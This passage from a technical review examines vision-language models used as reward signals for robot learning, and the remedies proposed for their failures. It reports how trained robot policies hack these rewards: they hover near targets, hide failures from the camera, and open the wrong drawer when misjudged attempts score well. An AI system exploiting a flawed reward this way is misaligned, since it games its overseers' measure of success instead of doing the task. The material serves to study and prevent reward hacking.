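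The comparison has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini received only the previous and current frames from the external camera, and on the real robot they scored only half as many frames as SOLE-R1 did. The researchers chose this input because it worked best on ten simple tasks, where adding the first frame or the wrist camera did not help, so the lack of this extra context was probably not the main problem for those models. Second, an episode counts as a success if the condition held at any moment, even if the robot lifts a can and then drops it. The results therefore do not show whether the robots kept what they achieved.

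### False credit or a weak signal

Schroeder and colleagues investigated why training failed by comparing perceived success with true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicted in an episode, and true success is the highest true reward, both averaged over episodes. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking, and low values for both indicate that the reward was too weak or noisy to learn from. Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures were more often due to a weak signal.

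The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure one main cause. The figures are percentages of each model's failures.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Object's state unclear in an incomplete view | 29 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
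| Hallucinated success | 9 | 42 | 38 | 35 |
| Other | 13 | 15 | 12 | 10 |

Misperception explains most of the failures of the general-purpose models. For GPT-5, hallucinated success and credit for appearances make up 60 per cent of failures, while the two categories closest to missing time and missing views make up 25 per cent. For SOLE-R1, the shares are 24 and 63 per cent. These are shares of each model's own failures, so they don't show that SOLE-R1 misses brief events more often than GPT-5 does. When a model hallucinates success less often, the events it can't see make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

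The categories also overlap. Schroeder and colleagues count a missed latch release as a temporal error, but the release may have happened between two queries, behind the gripper, or in full view with hardly any change in the image. In the hallucination category, models mistook an object hidden by the gripper for one lifted off the table. That error involved both an incomplete view and a false inference, so the table doesn't show whether a second camera or a better model would have prevented it.

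Removing parts of SOLE-R1's training showed more clearly which parts prevent false credit and which prevent weak signals. Removing the written reasoning mostly weakened the signal. Progress estimates became flatter and noisier, and SOLE-R1 reacted too little to small events such as the fingers closing on an object. Removing the realistic failures, which left only expert videos with reversed stretches, substantially increased reward hacking. Agents learned to hover near the target or hide the failure from the camera. Reversed video is therefore a poor substitute for real failure, probably because a reversed success still consists of competent movements. Removing the general spatial and temporal data also increased hacking and lowered overall success.

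SOLE-R1 therefore under-rewards some real progress to avoid rewarding false progress. When it is unclear whether the gripper holds an object, the model tends to give a low score. A robot that has nearly grasped the object then earns little reward and may never repeat the movement. Agents in these runs repeatedly tapped a handle or grasped an object without getting any further. False rewards do more harm than missed ones because they move the policy towards the wrong behaviour. They are also harder to detect, since a hacked run's reward curve looks like a successful one's, while a run with a weak signal visibly fails to progress.

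Despite this caution, SOLE-R1 sometimes assigns moderate progress to a gripper near a handle. Because the program gives the agent this score as a reward at every step, the agent keeps receiving reward while it hovers there.

### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues chose a similar trade-off without training the reward model at all. Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction. It needs three to ten expert demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. The program cuts each into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive steps, so most clips show an unfinished task. A second model reads the current instruction and examples of the reward model's mistakes, and proposes a better instruction. The program keeps the proposal if it raises

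O = TNR + 0.01 · TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips it accepts. The weight of 0.01 means that raising TNR by one percentage point adds as much to the score as raising TPR from 0 to 100%. A model that always outputs 0 would already score 1 on this measure, so the researchers ran the search ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

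The table shows what happened to three tasks, as percentages of clips that the model rewarded.

| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |

For the nut, the model still misses most successes, but it gives no false rewards on these clips. In the main experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues gave the reward only once, at the end of the episode, which removes the agent's incentive to linger. The new instructions raised success rates on four simulated tasks by up to 40 per cent. The researchers also tested a real robot on one task, putting a lid on a pot, with three training runs. The agent did about as well as one trained on true success, and after about 100 episodes its success rate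 was 20 per cent higher than with the original instruction.

The result supports misperception as the cause, since only the words changed while the camera and the number of frames stayed the same. In a related test that also supports this explanation, agents on two tasks did worse when the model received the full video or only the final frame than when it received five frames. A larger or newer model might use the longer history better.

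The zeros in the table apply only to clips from expert demonstrations, which contain half-finished attempts but no bizarre ones, such as a robot blocking the camera. Some of the new instructions also depend on details of the scene. One requires a green dot near the coffee machine, and another describes a blue stick as red because the model perceived it as red. These instructions are useful because they fit this model and camera, but the researchers acknowledge that they may fail if the visual conditions change.

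### Opening the wrong drawer

In the nut example, the researchers could detect the hacking because true success stayed at zero. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to detect, in which the robot gets better at the task but makes a particular mistake more often.

A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opened more than 20 millimetres further. The robot began with a policy learned from demonstrations. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, and the researchers tested the resulting policy from 512 fixed starting conditions, using the simulator's own record of the drawers. The reward came from Robometer, which estimated the probability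 of success from eight frames spread from the first step to the last. The robot received this reward once, at the end of each attempt.

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The margins of error are between 3 and 5 points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
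| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect persisted on a physical robot. The Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of 120 trials, up from an initial 8.3 per cent, while their success rate rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent. The policies trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer in 10 per cent of trials.

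A developer would probably have approved Robometer for this task. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures little happened, which made them easy to score. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54 per cent, hardly better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy. In the best case, an attempt τ that had probability p_0(τ) ends up with probability

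p(τ) ∝ p_0(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

When the penalty is strong, a kind of behaviour becomes more common if and only if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. A type of failure can therefore become more common even if successes score higher. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. For illustration, if β = 0.5 and every attempt receives the average reward of its kind, the formula raises successes from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while attempts in which little happened become less common. After training, the measured values were 27 per cent for successes and 25 per cent for wrong-drawer failures.

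Limited temporal context can't be the main cause of this failure, because the eight frames included the beginning and end of the episode and the drawers were in view. Even after the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer scored attempts on the middle drawer higher. Its scores reflected that the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. The policy learned the wrong behaviour even with a single reward at the end, which rules out both lingering and looping, so a better rule for giving rewards doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

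### A check before training

The formula can be used to test for this problem before training. The starting policy makes a set of attempts, a person or simulator labels the wrong-object failures, and the reward model scores all the attempts. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they would replace, training should make them more common. The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, a fraction of one training run. The prediction held in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who made it before training in seven of them.

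The most persuasive predictions came from a task in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with a second cube of nearly the same red beside it. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in one particular position, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore expected wrong stacks to increase only when the wrong cube was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and fell from 18 per cent to 0 in the other two they tested.

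The researchers repaired the reward by using the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then re-rendering the frames for Robometer to score. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer, the wrong one, now appeared to have done nothing. Training on this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. On the stacking task, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent.

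However, the check requires somebody to name the wrong behaviour in advance. It can also only score behaviour that the starting policy already shows, so it can miss ways of lingering or blocking the camera that a robot discovers only during training. The repair is even narrower because it needs a simulator during training and removes credit only for moving the wrong object. It would not help if the robot placed a book and then removed it, because the book is the object named in the instruction.

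### The case for collecting bad behaviour

Luo and colleagues conclude that reward models need training examples of the right action performed on the wrong object. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that the field should collect and publish failed, clumsy and even dangerous robot behaviour. They blame the shortage of failures in public datasets on imitation learning, because researchers don't want robots to imitate failures.

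One study compared the human rankings in RoboArena with those of three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and Generative Value Learning with GPT-5. For each pair of attempts at the same task, it checked whether the model ranked the two attempts in the same order as the human evaluator. Agreement was 72 to 77 per cent for picking and placing objects, in the low or middle 60s for turning objects and pouring, and 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

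In one video from the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another video, nuts spilled beside the plate while the scores from two models kept rising.

Tian and colleagues consider the objection that the models lack information such as touch and sound. They reply that people judged these attempts accurately without it, so missing observations can't fully explain the excessive rewards. This is a good reply about missing senses but a weaker one about missing time, because a person can watch the whole video and replay the collision, while a model that samples frames may miss it. The spill remains visible, so misperception is a more likely explanation there. The published result doesn't show whether the model missed the collision or saw it and failed to penalise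 it.

They ranked attempts by summing the model's rewards over every step. If those rewards are progress scores, the sum favours an attempt that looks half finished for a long time, just as rewarding a robot with the score at every step does. Some of the disagreement with people could therefore also come from the summing rather than the scores.

The researchers then gave Generative Value Learning examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions alone helped little. Adding images from real failures improved agreement by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, agreement improved by about 10 per cent, but only when the prompt also included a series of scores showing where the reward should drop. The researchers obtained these scores by sampling ten series from the model for a pair of attempts and keeping one that agreed with the human preference.

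These gains are modest and may be smaller on a new task, because the failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test. Tian and colleagues also did not train a robot on the improved rewards. Agents were trained on rewards from SOLE-R1, and removing realistic failures from that model's training data led to more reward hacking. Such data can teach a model to penalise a spill only if the spill appears in the frames the model receives.

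## How can a reward model be given memory?

A reward model needs a separate record of events that no longer appear in the frames it receives. The record can be a few sentences that the model passes to its next query, the stage that the task has reached, or data that a game or robot already stores. Even with a record that a book was placed, the model must lower its score if the book falls, so some researchers have added examples of setbacks to the training data.

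### Notes carried from one query to the next

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, introduce R²VLM, a model that keeps written notes. They cut the video into snippets of two or four seconds. For each snippet, the model receives four frames along with the notes it wrote after the previous one:

(c_t, p_t) = f(τ, v_t, c_(t−1))

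Here τ is the task description, v_t the new frames, c_(t−1) the old notes, c_t the updated notes and p_t the progress estimate, from 0 to 100. The notes break the task into steps and list which are complete and which remain. In one example, the task is to put a clean potato slice on the counter. After the robot has cut the potato and picked up a slice, the notes list washing and placing it as the remaining steps, and the estimate is 67.

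Notes can in principle handle "press red, then blue", because an entry such as "red button pressed" can stay in them however long the gap between the two presses. They also hold more than the single number that SOLE-R1 carries forward. Written reasoning doesn't provide this memory unless the model receives it again in later queries. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRIMO R1, which also reasons in writing before it estimates progress, but its input contains only images and the instruction, not its reasoning from earlier queries.

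The training videos for R²VLM came from ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks, and Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of people. Both datasets include start and end times for each step, which a larger model used to write example notes. The table compares the average error in percentage points and how often the estimate fell within the correct step's range.

| Model | Input | Error, ALFRED | Error, Ego4D | Correct step, ALFRED | Correct step, Ego4D |
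|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | up to 32 frames of the video so far | 18.4 | 25.0 | 50.5% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 16 frames of the video so far | 16.3 | 28.2 | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| Generative Value Learning, trained on the same data | video so far | 6.2 | 26.8 | 83.0% | 25.5% |
| R²VLM | 4 frames and notes | 2.2 | 19.3 | 91.7% | 31.8% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the general-purpose models are now old and had no training on these tasks. On ALFRED, most of R²VLM's advantage over them seems to come from being trained on the tasks. On Ego4D, where different people do the same task in different ways, R²VLM still picks the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

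Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also trained a version that received the whole video instead of notes. On Ego4D, it fell further behind the version with notes as the videos grew longer. Its response time also rose almost in proportion to video length, while that of the version with notes stayed constant.

### How a mistake stays in the notes

Suppose a robot drops a bottle opener behind a drawer, and the model writes in its notes that the opener is inside. By the next query, the frames that could correct this are gone, and the false entry is the only record. The model may then rely on it for the rest of the episode. If the model instead misses the completion of a step, its notes keep listing that step as pending, and the agent never gets credit for it.

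Mistakes are less serious if later video can reveal them. In one example, R²VLM drew up its first list of steps from general knowledge and revised it four seconds later, when the video showed that washing the spinach was one of the steps. If each query has a 30 per cent chance of correcting a visible mistake, fewer than 3 per cent remain after ten queries. A mistake about an object that stays out of sight may still be there after all ten.

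Training includes a reward for reducing the error from one snippet to the next, which encourages the model to correct its mistakes. Removing this reward raised the average error on ALFRED from 2.19 to 2.42. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did not measure how long individual mistakes last.

Lost achievements are a separate weakness. The training label is

p_t = 100 · (k + u) / n

where n is the number of steps, k the number completed so far and u the completed fraction of the current step. Every video shows an expert finishing the task, so this label never falls. The researchers also paired videos with instructions that match only the early steps, but in those cases the label stops rising and stays where it is. The format would allow the model to move "book on shelf" back to the list of remaining steps, but nothing in the labels teaches it to.

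### Tracking the stage

The current stage of a task is a much shorter summary of the past than a page of notes. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses stages to estimate progress in folding T-shirts because labels based on elapsed time are inconsistent. Some demonstrators take much longer than others to flatten a shirt, so the same flat shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

To avoid this, annotators mark when each stage begins and ends, and the program calculates the average share of time that each stage takes. In one set of demonstrations, the shares are 5 per cent for grabbing the shirt, 5 for moving it to the centre, 25 for flattening, 55 for folding and 10 for putting it in the corner. One network then identifies the stage and another estimates the progress within it, which the program combines as

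y = P + α · u

P is the total share of the earlier stages, α is the share of the current stage, and u is the progress within that stage, from 0 to 1. A shirt halfway through flattening scores 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.225.

If the network mistakes flattening for folding and u stays at 0.5, the score becomes 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625. In practice u may change too, because the second network takes the predicted stage as an input. The mistake also makes any increase in u add 2.2 times as much to the score as it should, because folding has 2.2 times the share of flattening.

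Chen, Yu and colleagues used the scores to choose which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should imitate. The program gives a short series of actions full weight if progress rises by more than 0.01 during it, usually partial weight if progress rises less, and zero weight if progress falls. A false jump from 0.225 to 0.625 would therefore give full weight to whatever the demonstrator was doing then. When the stage estimate recovers, the drop in progress would exclude good actions.

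The table shows how many of 12 attempts succeeded after 40,000 training steps. ReWiND is a reward model that estimates progress directly, without stages.

| Demonstrations used | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only those under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

The gain is large, despite the small number of attempts. However, these policies learned by imitating fixed recordings, so they could not search for behaviour that SARM scores too highly. The experiment supports using SARM to select data, but is weaker evidence for using it as a reward in trial-and-error learning.

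In a separate test, the researchers used each model's scores to sort 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. In one failure, the robot almost finished folding the shirt, then crumpled it again and put it in the corner. SARM's score followed these changes, while ReWiND gave the unfolded shirt in the corner a high score.

### A stage estimate is not always a stored stage

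SARM estimates the stage anew at each query from nine frames: the first frame of the episode and eight recent ones, spaced one second apart. This suits a shirt, whose shape shows what the robot has already done. Because SARM doesn't carry its estimate forward, it can correct a wrong stage at the next query.

However, SARM can only recover a stage from what its frames show. It loses a button press from a minute ago that left no visible trace, whereas a reward machine that detected the press would still have it on record. R²VLM's notes can preserve a fact that is no longer visible, but they can also preserve an error about it. SARM carries neither forward because it estimates the stage afresh each time.

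Stage methods also need defined stages. REDS, an earlier method, identifies the stage by comparing the image with a description of each subtask. Chen, Yu and colleagues consider this unreliable when the descriptions are similar. *SARM2* (2026) replaces task-specific stages with 22 classes based on action primitives, or basic movements, that many tasks share, which avoids new stage annotations for every task. But a label for the current movement doesn't by itself record how many times the robot has already made it, which matters for a task like "open the drawer twice".

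Having the model name the current stage doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. In Liang and colleagues' benchmark, models that did this before scoring still predicted a decline on about a third of the steps where the task was advancing.

### Making failures by running videos backwards

Successful demonstrations rarely show a score when to fall. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create the missing examples from the successes. The program picks a random frame i in a video of T frames, then plays the previous k frames in reverse:

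o_1, …, o_i, o_(i−1), …, o_(i−k)

The label for each frame is its original position divided by the number of frames in the video. If a 100-frame video plays to frame 60 and then rewinds 20 frames, the label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. A robot that has just grasped a cup appears to put it down again. To prevent ReWiND from counting frames, the researchers mark the position of only the first one. They also pair videos with the wrong instructions and set the labels for those pairs to zero.

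Reversal improved the scores for unsuccessful attempts. On 17 new simulated tasks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues checked whether the model ranked failures, near-successes and successes in the right order. The rank correlation was 0.82 with reversed videos and 0.56 without them.

The researchers then trained agents on eight new tasks in simulation. The average success rate over the middle half of the results was 79 per cent with ReWiND and about 40 per cent with the best competing reward model, Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training with ReWiND raised average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent, while training with Video-Language Critic raised it only from 8 to 10 per cent.

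When an agent succeeded, it also received a bonus and the episode ended. On the real robot, a person decided when the agent had succeeded. The results show that ReWiND can guide an agent towards a goal, but the experiments didn't test whether its score would fall if a finished task came undone, because episodes ended at success.

### Does a reversed video look like a dropped object?

Liang and colleagues object that a real setback, such as dropping an object, unfolds forward in time. In a reversed video of a grasp, the gripper lowers the cup to its starting place and lets go, whereas a dropped cup falls faster than the arm moves and may land on its side or roll off the table. A model trained on reversals might therefore learn to recognise backward motion but not a cup on the floor.

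Zhang, Luo and colleagues accept that some reversed videos are physically implausible, but argue that this shouldn't matter because the model won't encounter such videos in use. This is a reason to think the artificial examples do little harm, but not to think they teach the model about real drops.

SARM, which also trains on reversed frames, provides better evidence. Without them, it recognised 9 of the 12 failed robot attempts instead of all 12, and 9 of the 12 partial successes instead of 11. Reversed frames therefore help with some real failures, but they don't replace real failures in training. SOLE-R1 led to more reward hacking when the only setbacks it was trained on were reversed videos.

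Liang and colleagues describe two newer approaches to the same problem. World Value Models (2026) trains on video clips whose frames are in their original order, repeated or reversed, with progress labels to match. Unlike ReWiND, it includes examples of a robot standing still, made by repeating frames, in which progress should stay level. The examples of falling progress still come from reversed video, so the same objection applies.

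Retry-supervised value learning, or ReTVL (2026), learns from real setbacks. People mark the moments in demonstrations where an action goes wrong and the demonstrator tries again, and the model learns preferences between moments around the retry. For example, a moment when the cup is in the gripper should rank above one when it has just slipped out. These videos run forward and show what actually happens to the object, which answers the objection. But people have to mark the retries, and the model can learn only from mistakes that demonstrators happened to make. A demonstrator who notices a slip will usually correct it, while an untrained robot may carry on with an empty gripper.

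### Remembering and reacting are different abilities

A model can react well to setbacks without remembering much. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately on 35 two-armed tasks. In the reversal test, a successful video plays forwards and then backwards, and the score should rise and then fall. In the memory test, the robot repeats actions and returns to scenes that look alike, but it has completed more of the task each time, so the score should keep rising.

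The table gives correlations multiplied by 100. The first row is a calculation for a score that measures only elapsed time.

| Model | Ordinary successful video | Forwards, then backwards | Similar scenes at different stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| TOPReward, 32 billion parameters | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 |
| Robometer | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4 | 81.4 | 55.6 |
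| Flora-Rewarder | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 |

TOPReward, which uses the probability that a general-purpose model assigns to the answer that the task is complete, scores very well on the memory test. But elapsed time alone would score even higher, so a high score on that test means little unless the model also does well on reversed videos. Robometer shows the opposite pattern. It was trained partly on reversed videos and handles them well, but it can't estimate how much of the task is done when the scene looks familiar.

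GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder did well on both tests. GPT-6.1 Sol's prompt included instructions to keep credit for completed effects and to revise its estimate if the task went backwards. Its results suggest that a strong general-purpose model can combine memory with correction if it receives the history and clear rules. On a different robot, however, its memory score fell from 89.8 to 78.0, while its accuracy at separating successes from failures hardly changed.

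Reversed videos are also an easy test for models trained on them. A harder test uses real errors, after which the robot carries on, repairs the damage, or tries to repair it and fails. The model's score has to fall at the error. It should rise during an attempted repair, then keep rising if the repair worked and fall if it didn't. The model passes on a video only if its score changes correctly at every stage.

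By this measure, GPT-6.1 Sol got 32.5 per cent right and Robometer got 24.8. Guessing each direction by coin flip would get about 17 per cent. The best result, 38.8 per cent, came from a version of Robo-Dopamine that was trained on failures and recoveries and given one demonstration of each task. Several models raised their scores during an attempted repair but failed to lower them when it didn't work.

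### Reading the state instead of the picture

In a game or simulator, a program may be able to look up whether the task is complete, as MineDojo's success checks do. For "put the diamond in the chest", it can check that the chest contains the diamond. Checking that the diamond has left the agent's inventory isn't enough, because the agent could have thrown it on the ground.

The current state may not show how many times somebody rang a bell or which button they pressed first. When a task depends on such facts, the program has to log events as they occur and apply a rule to the log, as a reward machine does.

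Simulator data can also prevent stages from being misidentified. Chen, Yu and colleagues describe an earlier method, DrS, that reads the stage from the simulator and trains a separate network for each stage to distinguish good from bad behaviour. This identifies the stage reliably, but it requires the full simulator state, which isn't available in a real kitchen.

Agents don't necessarily learn fastest from an accurate reward. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compared R²VLM with a simulator reward that gives 1 point whenever an agent completes a step of its task. R²VLM's reward for an action was the resulting increase in estimated progress. The agents had already learned some household skills and then trained on new tasks for 50,000 more steps. The results are averages over tasks with two to five steps.

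| Reward | Steps completed per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None, before further training | 2.20 | 42% |
| Simulator, 1 point per completed step | 2.02 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without R²VLM's training | 1.87 | 37% |
| R²VLM | 2.45 | 50% |

The simulator's reward was correct but gave no guidance between completed steps, and the agents did not improve. R²VLM produced modest gains but did not increase the share of five-step tasks completed. The success rates for the shorter tasks are all multiples of 5 per cent, which is consistent with about 20 tasks per length, so a gain of 10 points could be two tasks. Still, the experiment suggests that it is sensible to let the program decide whether a step is complete and have the vision model give smaller rewards for approaching it.

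Vision is also still needed for goals that no variable records. A game can count the planks in a house, but it doesn't record whether the house looks haunted. If the vision model judges only the house's appearance, its errors can't make the plank count wrong, although an agent may still learn to exploit that judgement.

### Checking conditions on a real robot

A robot can measure its own joint positions and often how far its gripper has closed, but it has no comparable measurements of the objects around it. A switch can detect that a drawer is shut, but not that a bottle opener is inside. Detecting the opener would take another sensor, such as a scale under the drawer or an electronic tag on the opener, and neither would detect a stain on a table. Instead of writing a reward for every task, engineers would have to choose and install sensors for it.

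Some systems use vision models to supply the missing event log. In Liang and colleagues' ARS, agents based on vision-language models verify events throughout an attempt, and the system builds the progress score from the confirmed events. Another system, Thea, checks an observation against a post-condition, a statement that must be true after an action. It returns "process", "success" or "failure" with supporting evidence.

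An explicit condition, such as "the stain is gone", makes it harder to mistake movement for success, and naming the destination helps detect when an object is put in the wrong basket. But a camera-based check has the same limits as any other camera-based reward, so it can't confirm what is inside a closed drawer.

Having a person check the result may be the most practical option. Zhang, Luo and colleagues relied on a person to judge success because someone already had to reset the scene between attempts. They could not simply set a threshold on ReWiND's score, since its range varied across new tasks. In the drawer example, the person resetting the scene could look inside the drawer first.

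### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Frames per query | Delay | Extra labels | Extra data or sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes, as in R²VLM | 4 | A snippet of 2 to 4 seconds in recorded video, then up to 1,024 tokens of writing | Start and end of every step, and example notes | None |
| Stage estimates, as in SARM | 9 | One pass through each of two networks | Stage boundaries | Joint positions |
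| Reversed videos, as in ReWiND | All frames so far | One pass through the network | None for the setbacks | A success signal during training |
| Retry supervision, as in ReTVL | Set by the reward model | Set by the reward model | Moments where a retry occurs | None |
| Reading the state | 0 | Very little | A rule for each task or event | Game or simulator access, or suitable sensors |

Notes save the most computation on long tasks. Suppose a task lasts ten minutes and the model gives a score every four seconds, with four new frames each time. Over 150 queries, a model with notes processes 600 frames. A model that processes the whole video again at each query processes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 150) = 45,300 frames, unless it can reuse earlier calculations. Using notes still takes considerable computation, however, because R²VLM has 7 billion parameters and writes text before every score, while SARM's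 main network has 60 million parameters.

SARM's drawback is the annotation it requires. The researchers marked the stages in 700 shirt-folding demonstrations, 200 of them in finer detail. With only the 500 coarsely marked ones, the model classified 32 of the 36 robot attempts correctly, so the less detailed labels gave most of the benefit. Showing the model a longer stretch of video did not help. When Chen, Yu and colleagues spaced the same number of frames two seconds apart instead of one, doubling the time covered, the model classified only 28 attempts correctly. They suggest that it missed important moments between frames.

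Reversed videos are the easiest training examples of setbacks to produce, because a program can make them from any demonstration. Training on them adds no computation when the model later scores an agent. It also adds no memory, so a model with a one-second window is still limited to one second.

### The diamond and the chest

The chest example requires both memory and an accurate judgement of what happened. The first agent puts the diamond in the chest, and the second agent keeps it. The game again displays both inventories while the chest is open.

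A model with notes can record whether the diamond moved and keep that entry after the lid closes, so it can tell the two agents apart for the rest of the episode. If the diamond moves between two frames, or the model mistakes another item for it, the entry can't be corrected from later frames because they show the lid closed.

A stage tracker might divide the task into approaching the chest, opening it, moving the diamond and closing the lid. A model like SARM can use the sight of the open chest only if it occurred in the last eight seconds or so. After that, a closed chest could mean that the agent has finished or that it hasn't started. A program that stores the stage avoids this ambiguity, but only if the stage was identified correctly in the first place. The model could also learn to treat the closing lid as proof of success, and would then give the second agent full credit. This error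 is particularly likely if training includes only complete demonstrations, because in all of them an agent that has opened and closed the chest has also put the diamond inside.

Training on setbacks helps if the agent takes the diamond out again in view of the camera. Reversed video contains this movement, and it looks realistic here because an item moving between two slots looks much the same in either direction. Training on reversed video doesn't help when a short window contains only the closed lid. It also doesn't provide examples of the second agent's failure, in which the diamond never moves.

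Reading the state gives the right answer for both agents, whatever the camera recorded. If another player removes the diamond after the lid closes, checking the chest's contents again detects the removal, while the notes and the stored stage would still show the task as done. For the robot with the bottle opener and the drawer, the same check requires a sensor inside the drawer or someone to open it.
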